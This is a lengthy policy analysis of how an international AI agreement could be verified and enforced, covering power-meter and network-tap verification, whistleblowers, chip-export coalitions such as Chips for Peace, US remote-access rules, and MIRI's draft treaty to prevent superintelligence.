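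They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. As of June 2026 the gateway was only a design. It would make it hard to send the results of an undeclared run out through the cables, but would not stop the run itself. It would also need guards or cameras to stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines network taps with several of the methods above. The taps would capture evidence, operators would commit to their records in advance, and the verifier would check a random sample on computers with no outside connection.

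Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network instead of reading the data sent over it. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to anything else. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The restriction suits data centres that only run finished models, but their owners could no longer switch to large training runs.

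Power meters are simpler to install, but researchers had barely tested them against cheating until 2026. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power meter could not rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on its type and the numbers involved, so the same power reading can be consistent with very different amounts of computation.

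In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of operation run faster than those the operator declared. With the tightest restrictions, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the most work that could go undetected fell to 5.9%. In a fleet of a million similar chips, that would equal the capacity of 59,000 chips, almost three times the gap in the counting illustration. This is an upper limit, and a real cheater might hide much less.

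A second test gave a better result by checking what kind of work a chip was doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the readings while the chip was idle or running a finished model. A detector learned those patterns and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when disguised in five different ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds.

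This is the most encouraging technical result of the year for verification, but the test used one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector. The detector also relies on reference recordings, and if an operator corrupts them, it can miss hidden training without giving any sign of a problem.

Another difficulty is that the agreement would allow undeclared training below the threshold. A data centre doing such training would have to include it in the reference recordings, and Kimpson found that training in the reference can make the detector miss training later. The method therefore seems better suited to sites that promise to do no training.

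### Inspectors and employees

Physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, install cameras and compare a site's activity with its declarations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside a laboratory's staff and can question them would make it extremely difficult to train a model unnoticed. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but they also need leads to undeclared ones.

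Employees can supply leads on undeclared runs. A large run needs people to buy equipment, maintain it and write the training code, and some of them may object. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new devices, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

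A secret run is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If 200 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the government picks 20 loyal people and each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of a report falls to 2%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why whistleblowers are better protection against cheating by a company than by a state. A state can also forbid employees to travel or threaten their families.

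The United Nations brief also recommends protecting employees who report on their employers. Under a bilateral agreement, protection would have to work across borders, which could mean offering asylum to the other country's engineers. Either government might treat such an offer by the other as recruiting spies.

### Showing compliance without showing secrets

The methods that work best today are also among the most intrusive. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as an important reason arms control is so difficult. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre, 2023).

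Their argument can be written as a condition. Let $a_{\min}$ be the least access that would convince one side, and $a_{\max}$ the most that the other side can safely allow. Agreement is possible only if

$$a_{\min} \leq a_{\max}$$

This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI because permitted and sensitive work can share a building. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data moves between them. Daley points out that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

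New technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can also make espionage more effective. AI that lets monitors detect a hidden run from fewer records would lower $a_{\min}$, but it would also lower $a_{\max}$ if it could work out a company's research plans from those records. The inspected side must also consider what a rival with better systems might learn from stored data in five years.

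Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying can lead a government to release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other government then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

Cryptography is a partial remedy. With privacy-preserving computation, which Lawfare describes as a possible solution, a company runs an agreed program on its private data and shares only the result. The other side can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. In principle, the result could show only whether a training run stayed below the threshold.

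The strongest version, a zero-knowledge proof, still requires too much computation for a large training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Shavit's alternative is a neutral cluster that both sides trust, which brings back the problem of building one. A proof also covers only the data that the company submits, so it cannot show that the company has no other data centre.

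Daley proposes a broader requirement called "filterability". The inspected side should be able to check what monitors collected, what they kept and whom they gave it to. Engineers would test in advance how much each report reveals, including when an analyst combines it with many others. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filterability also can't restrict what an intelligence agency learns from satellites, job advertisements or informants.

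It would help to ask for less information. A secretariat that only needs to know when a large run begins, roughly how big it is and when it ends does not need to see the model, its training data or its code. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China* says that developers of verification tools need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most. Amodo makes such tools and would profit from demand for them, but the request is reasonable, because engineers cannot minimise what a system reveals until someone decides what it must prove.

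### How much doubt to accept

No combination of these methods will prove that a country has no undeclared run. Negotiators would have to decide what size of hidden run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They can measure what a given standard would require, but measurement can't settle which standard to choose, as the 1963 argument over three or seven inspections showed.

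Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion in a large underground chamber. This was physically possible, but they assumed conditions that made it look easy and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue the same way about four broad routes of evasion: hidden clusters, runs spread over many sites, false records and training methods that need less computation. All four are real, so it is useful to ask how difficult and risky each would be for a government that would lose a great deal if caught.

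False alarms require a similar choice. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, a million chips would produce more than 110,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could choose to respond only when thousands of chips raised an alarm together, as they probably would during a large run. That would make the number of alarms manageable, but smaller hidden runs would escape notice.

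Speed matters as much as accuracy in monitoring, because discovering a run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides evidence of a breach but no warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and responses that start with closer inspection and can go as far as suspending access to markets.

Joint testing could narrow the disagreement before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also recommends starting technical work before negotiations become politically possible, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

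*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. This would require secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial verification system that governments could expand quickly when they wanted to. The 2026 tests are a start on the inspection methods, but no two governments have begun to build the system.

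Even with good instruments, Washington and Beijing might reasonably accept different risks. A government that mainly wants time to prepare might accept a 2% error in the chip count if monitors could usually find the 145-day run in the illustration within two months. A government that thinks the first such model would give its owner a permanent advantage might reject even a 0.8% error, which stretches the run to a year.

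## Coalition proposals: reaching non-members through chips and trade

A treaty between the United States and China alone would leave more than 190 states outside it, and some of them might buy chips, hire researchers and continue work that the treaty restricts. The parties could decide what to sell to, buy from and share with those states. The ozone treaties used a trade ban this way, and nuclear suppliers set conditions on selling reactors and fuel. Several proposals apply the idea to AI, mostly through advanced chips, which few countries can make.

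### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition that would begin with the United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia. Members would hold frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips, and perhaps to large amounts of rented computing power and the weights of high-risk models.

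The allies have to join first because they control the supply of frontier chips. A central organisation would publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts, other members and national intelligence services would look for lapses. A state that failed to comply could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

Expelling a member that breaches the treaty has an advantage over the default rules of treaty law, because it hurts the violator without releasing everyone else from the limits. Expulsion would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

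O'Keefe leaves many questions open, including what the safety standards would contain, how much checking compliance would cost, where the money would come from, whether governments would regulate their own AI projects strictly, and whether China would be a member. O'Keefe acknowledges that a coalition without China would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry.

The United States has since assembled Pax Silica, a coalition with some of the same members but a different purpose. It had 24 signatories by September 2026 and aims to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Pax Silica shows that allies will coordinate on chips, but not that they would do so to enforce safety rules.

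### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would check whether a government had adopted minimum standards and was able to enforce them. Each government would regulate its own developers, so fewer foreigners would see the developers' secrets.

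One possible standard would require licences for training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, for companies that train large models and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would complete a $10^{24}$ FLOP run in about 29 days.

Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell chips to those states. Similarly, the United States can bar airlines from a country whose government falls short of international aviation safety standards.

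*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a stronger version of its proposal. In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to impose the trade restrictions. In the stronger version, a state must put them into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others punish a violator, but under the stronger version a government that stopped enforcing the rules would risk its own access to trade. However, if a large market left, others might follow.

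Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could start the scheme, with no particular state having to join first. It would not need a treaty. States that joined would keep their access to those players' markets, so the incentive to join would depend on how much of the world market the players represented. Small states could also ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

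The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car part. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking products through the supply chain and marking digital files, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone gave up on a comparable ban on goods made with CFCs. A ban on selling uncertified AI services would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on products made with their help.

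The proposal excludes military AI and leaves open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, be independent or include companies as partners. It also assumes enough agreement on the minimum standards.

### A pause that depends on a test

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Crossing a compute threshold would not by itself stop a training run, but it would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the state would have to make the developer pause.

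The treaty would cover its parties' public and private developers, ideally including military ones. Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Unlike several of the proposals they review, theirs has no exemption for an international laboratory.

The paper leaves the safety institutes to set the compute threshold. The proposals it reviews start regulation anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach $10^{21}$ FLOP in about 42 minutes and $10^{25}$ FLOP in more than nine months.

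The test itself is the bigger difficulty. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so developers could pass and still build something dangerous. Countries may also let only their own institutes examine models closely. If an American institute cleared a model that Chinese experts thought dangerous, the treaty would give China no procedure for overruling that decision.

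States that stay out of the treaty lose nothing under the listed provisions. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising ways to attract members, but include neither in the treaty. They are clearer about which states must join than about how to persuade them.

### Starting without the two leaders

Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states, have substantial economies but do not lead in frontier AI. The most ambitious plan for them would create a coalition to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to join. It would take effect once members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

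Members would restrict AI-related exports to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state crossed agreed lines in AI research, the members would impose penalties together. These would rise from tighter export controls to economic isolation and, in extreme cases, claims of self-defence. Acting together would make it harder to single out one member for retaliation. In return, members would gain some influence over a danger that none could reduce alone.

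The entry condition is a poor test of whether members control enough of the chip supply chain. The EU and India together would roughly meet it, and they would bring the Dutch firm ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, but the coalition could begin without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. A condition based on shares of the chip supply chain would be closer to the ozone protocol's, which required members to account for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

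Members might also leave the coalition under pressure. Even for a milder effort to reduce dependence, Brookings expects that Washington could threaten to restrict processors, tighten cloud contracts or use its security ties to discourage participation. Restrictions on processors could affect Japan's Noetra project, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop models for robots and industry. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep members in the coalition, but would also deter some countries from joining.

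Brookings advises middle powers to pool their strengths to gain choice and bargaining power, without using their place in the supply chain as a weapon. Forethought goes further, suggesting that they threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States unless they get access to American frontier AI, though it acknowledges that this is far outside current political debate. The threat might win access, but it would do little to restrain AI development, and carrying it out would give China the chip-making equipment that other coalition plans would withhold.

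### How concentrated the supply is

According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced ones. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the smallest features on advanced chips. Other essential materials and equipment come from Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain.

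This lets a coalition block supply at several points, but any of several governments could weaken the block. For example, the Netherlands could keep selling machines, or Taiwan could accept a questionable customer.

MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete, so an outsider's usable stock would shrink. This argument is persuasive for a coalition that includes China, but it does not show that a coalition without China could hold it back indefinitely, because China has far more engineers, money and industry than any other likely outsider.

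### What American controls have achieved

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In early 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

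The Biden administration tried to close such routes in January 2025 with a rule that required licensing worldwide, sorted countries into several tiers and controlled the weights of advanced models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A replacement did not arrive until November 2026.

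The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to computing above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of peak throughput, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

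A company could not easily avoid the limit by splitting a run among several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving restricted customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too.

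It is too early to judge the results, because data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions the legal basis, since the Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

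Smuggling is harder to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. Published estimates for 2024 range from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. Even 10,000 H100s, if gathered in one place, could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a month. The controls have clearly made large-scale training harder for Chinese companies, but the evidence that they have delayed it and made it more expensive is stronger than the evidence that they have prevented it.

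Frequent changes to export controls also make them less effective as leverage. In 2025 the US government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments increasingly use such controls unilaterally and bargain over them in trade deals, which puts the controls' credibility at risk. If non-members expect to negotiate an exemption, they have less reason to accept a coalition's safety standards.

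### China's chips and China's controls

China is trying to reproduce each stage of the chip supply chain. MIRI says progress is slow because the machines and processes are so complex. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. China can make AI chips without such machines, but the chips are harder to make and perform worse.

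If Chinese factories eventually made more chips than China needed, a country outside the American coalition could buy them when the coalition refused to sell. The US government has already tried to discourage this, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American export rules.

China also has its own export controls, which it justifies on national security grounds. In 2020 it began requiring export licences for some AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. It has also required licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, since August 2023, and for several rare earth elements since April 2025. China produces most of the world's supply of these materials, so it has some leverage over the countries that make chips.

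China's controls on AI technology could support a joint policy towards outsiders if the United States and China both joined the treaty. As long as the two remain rivals, each has a reason to supply countries that the other has cut off.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Once its developer has published the weights, no government can reliably recall every copy. So even if a coalition prevented a country from training a frontier model, it might be unable to stop that country from using an open-weight one.

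A rough calculation shows the difference. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. If $N$ chips each have peak speed $R$ and achieve a fraction $u$ of it, the number of copies they can run at once is

$$n = \frac{N \times R \times u}{2 \times P \times s}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $s$ the number of tokens each copy produces per second. Suppose 750 H100s run at 10% of peak, with $P$ at 100 billion and $s$ at 50. They could support about 7,500 copies. The same cluster would need more than ten years for the $10^{26}$-FLOP run described above.

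Chip controls can limit how widely a non-member uses a downloaded model, but they can't prevent the download. The coalition can require tests before release if the developer is in a member state. If the developer is elsewhere, members can forbid their own companies to use the model but have little control over anyone else. O'Keefe would extend export controls to the weights of models known to pose a large risk, which would require identifying the risk before the weights are published.

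Such a rule would disadvantage states that do not build frontier models. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are available very cheaply, and recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case a foreign government restricts access to closed ones. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users until the government lifted the controls. Countries that remember this will want something dependable in return for giving up open-weight models, which they can keep once they have downloaded them.

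### Coercion, trade law and self-supply

States outside a coalition could reasonably object that a few rich countries had written the rules and then threatened everyone else's economy. SIPRI argues that coercive, unilateral use of export controls jeopardises the legitimacy of the multilateral system for controlling dangerous goods. The objection is understandable given a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. According to Brookings, the letter said that states could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. One likely target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

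Trade law is another obstacle. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most bans and quotas on imports and exports (ACSS 2025). Article XXI allows exceptions for essential security interests, including in an international emergency. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, a view the United States rejects. A ban on selling chips to a military rival would be easier to defend under that exception than a ban on goods that an uncertified chatbot helped design.

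In practice, the WTO could do little in the near term to stop either ban. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can leave it unresolved by appealing. CEPR's *Non-economic objectives, globalisation and multilateral trade cooperation* attributes the WTO's failure to restrain such measures to geopolitical conflict and disagreement among major members. Weak enforcement makes it easier for a coalition to act and for outsiders to retaliate.

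Controls can also encourage outsiders to build their own supply, as China is doing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that excessive controls would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets. It favoured sorting countries into tiers, with better terms for partners, and using chips to reach deals with states aligned with neither side. Some loss of leverage seems unavoidable, but a new chip industry takes many years to build. A coalition that needed only a few years for safety research might therefore accept losing its leverage later.

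### What joiners would get

Benefit-sharing is the main reply to the charge of coercion. O'Keefe suggests that member states could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training for local institutions and cash. Poorer states would help design the package from the start. O'Keefe concedes that many of these states think similar promises under the nuclear regime fell short.

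Other proposals offer different kinds of help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building skills and computing infrastructure and running joint projects that use AI for public goods. MIRI's proposal would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work and have the major economies pay much of the early cost of monitoring. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington expand other countries' access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own.

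A member might also take the benefits and leave. Let $V$ be the value of what it receives, $r$ the share it could keep after leaving, and $D$ what it would gain by breaking the rules. If the lost benefits are the only penalty, it has a reason to stay when

$$(1 - r)V > D$$

If the benefits are worth 10 units and a state can keep 80% of them after leaving, it loses only 2 units by leaving. If it can keep 10%, it loses 9. Chips and model weights have a high $r$, the share a state keeps, which is why O'Keefe warns against giving members assets they could keep after defecting.

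Online access has a low $r$ because the supplier can switch it off, but Brookings wants middle powers to limit that dependence. A treaty could reduce the problem by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and allowing suspension only after an independent body found a breach. The supplier would give up some leverage, and the member would get a stronger guarantee than a company's terms of service provide.

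A fair path to membership would matter as much as the benefits. Trager and colleagues cite an example from aviation of helping a state meet the standard, in which a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan led experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train its officials on site. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that many states adopt international standards against money laundering without being full members of the body that sets them.

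The American remote-access rule has no comparable path. It restricts companies according to where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so a Chinese developer would remain restricted even if it passed a safety audit. A coalition that wanted Chinese developers to adopt its safety standards would have to offer them access to computing in return.

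## A full draft treaty against superintelligence

Most proposals for an AI treaty describe what it should achieve and leave the wording to diplomats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. It gives some answer to every question that a basic text tends to leave open, including who pays. The answers depend on one another, because a limit on training needs a limit on research to stay meaningful, and both need some response to states that ignore them.

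### Limits on training and chips

Article I bars parties from developing superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test an unbuilt model against that definition, so in practice the draft relies on numerical limits. It presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, even if the developer has another aim, such as improving translation.

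| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
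| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The training limits are also low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have probably passed $10^{26}$, a hundred times the prohibited level. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but bar companies from training larger successors.

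The middle band would affect many ordinary developers. A Brazilian university, for example, would need the consent of two foreign governments to train a model with $10^{23}$ FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s less than three days.

Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites, where monitors would check how operators use the chips. That deadline looks unrealistic, since the paper's timetable allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

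### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus and pay its regular budget. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and update the definitions. The body's head could change the thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either member could veto it.

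This is a good way to keep definitions current, because changes don't have to wait for a round of ratifications. It also gives the United States and China unusual power over the other parties. Even an amendment to the treaty itself would take effect for every party once those two agreed, instead of binding only the states that accept it. The other parties could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

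*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-seat council instead. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, all the parties would elect the other ten members, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Smaller states would probably prefer this council, but the United States and China probably would not, because other governments could outvote them on access to their own data centres.

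Under the two-member version, smaller states' main reason to join is access to hardware. Parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in a party's territory, though the paper suggests ending this access if necessary.

### How the threshold ages

The cluster limit is meant to make a prohibited run impractical on chips that nobody monitors. Suppose each of $n$ chips performs $r$ operations per second, an ability takes $C$ FLOP to reach today, and better methods divide that figure by $a$ every year. After $y$ years, the time needed to reach the same ability is

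$$t = \frac{C}{n \times r \times a^{y}}$$

Sixteen chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, would take about five years to complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, and the same 16 chips could complete the run needed for that ability in about 67 days. The table shows how this time changes with the assumed rate. The twofold and sixfold rates are the ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

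| Yearly fall in computation needed | Days at the start | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Twofold | 1,808 | 904 | 226 | 57 |
| Threefold | 1,808 | 603 | 67 | 7 |
| Sixfold | 1,808 | 301 | 8 | 0.2 |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. After a year at the sixtyfold rate, 16 chips would need only a month. The draft, which Barnett co-wrote, also assumes that each chip does more work, by using less precise arithmetic and 50% of its capacity. This cuts the initial five years to two.

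The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits. But to offset three years of threefold annual progress, it would have to cut the training limit to about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and the cluster limit to 0.6 of an H100. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and eventually for home computers. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

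The ban on further training of older models is weak from the start because it begins at $10^{23}$ FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips could reach in about six months, or in ten weeks under the paper's own assumptions. Some strong older models are open-weight, so a patient group could break this rule with hardware that the treaty lets it keep.

The calculation for new models may be too pessimistic, however, because it applies the same rate of progress to clusters of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. Developers at the frontier have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which ability depends on whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or computation:

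$$\text{ability} = \min(A, T)$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computation used in training. If $T$ is already smaller than $A$, a better algorithm doesn't help, so a group with 16 chips would gain nothing however much the published methods improved.

Reality probably lies between this case and uniform progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the size of the effect to future work. Sixteen chips would therefore probably need more than 67 days after three years. A treaty could not safely rely on that, because a single new method designed for small clusters could shorten the time.

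### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them unavoidable here. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. They also worry that methods unlike today's might need far fewer chips, so the treaty's limits on hardware would achieve little.

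Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading a training run across sites to escape monitoring;
- better techniques for making AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled activities under supervision, but parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

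To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. A small team working on an unusual method with ordinary computers could easily be outside the group officials watch.

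A ban on AI methods would have an uncertain legal footing, at least in the United States. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI methods would be harder to defend than nuclear secrecy, because universities and companies around the world already develop and publish them.

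The line between permitted and banned research would also be hard to draw. A technique that makes a hospital's model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one. Researchers could ask the Technical Body for a ruling, but the draft provides no independent body to hear an appeal. The boundary could also change during a project.

A government could also use the monitoring of researchers to harass people it dislikes. The paper acknowledges this danger but argues that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will think it accepts a certain loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one.

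The evidence on scale suggests a narrower ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that if most efficiency gains come from working with very large amounts of computation, a cap on training would itself slow the research. Negotiators could then focus the ban on methods for small or scattered clusters and allow most other work. Barnett is probably still right that a pause of more than a few months would need some restriction on research.

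AI systems that do research are a more serious problem, because interviews and employment records cover only people. The draft's commentary says that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is out of date, since the leading companies now use models for a growing share of their own AI research. Monitors would therefore have to check what people do with existing models, as well as whether they train new ones. Barnett notes that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

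### Fast deadlines and two vetoes

A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation under Article XI. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council finds a breach, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

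Even these deadlines may be too long. At the speed used above, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three days, so a violator could finish training before its explanation was due. Deleting the model afterwards would not reassure anyone, because developers make many copies during ordinary training, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem for that reason. Article XI would work better against a hidden stock of chips, which inspectors could find before anyone used it.

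Challenge inspections have a different weakness, which is that the Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of its own territory, even though the treaty requires hosts to admit inspectors within 24 hours and allows up to 20 inspections of a country each year. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for this procedure, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless its own council votes to stop it.

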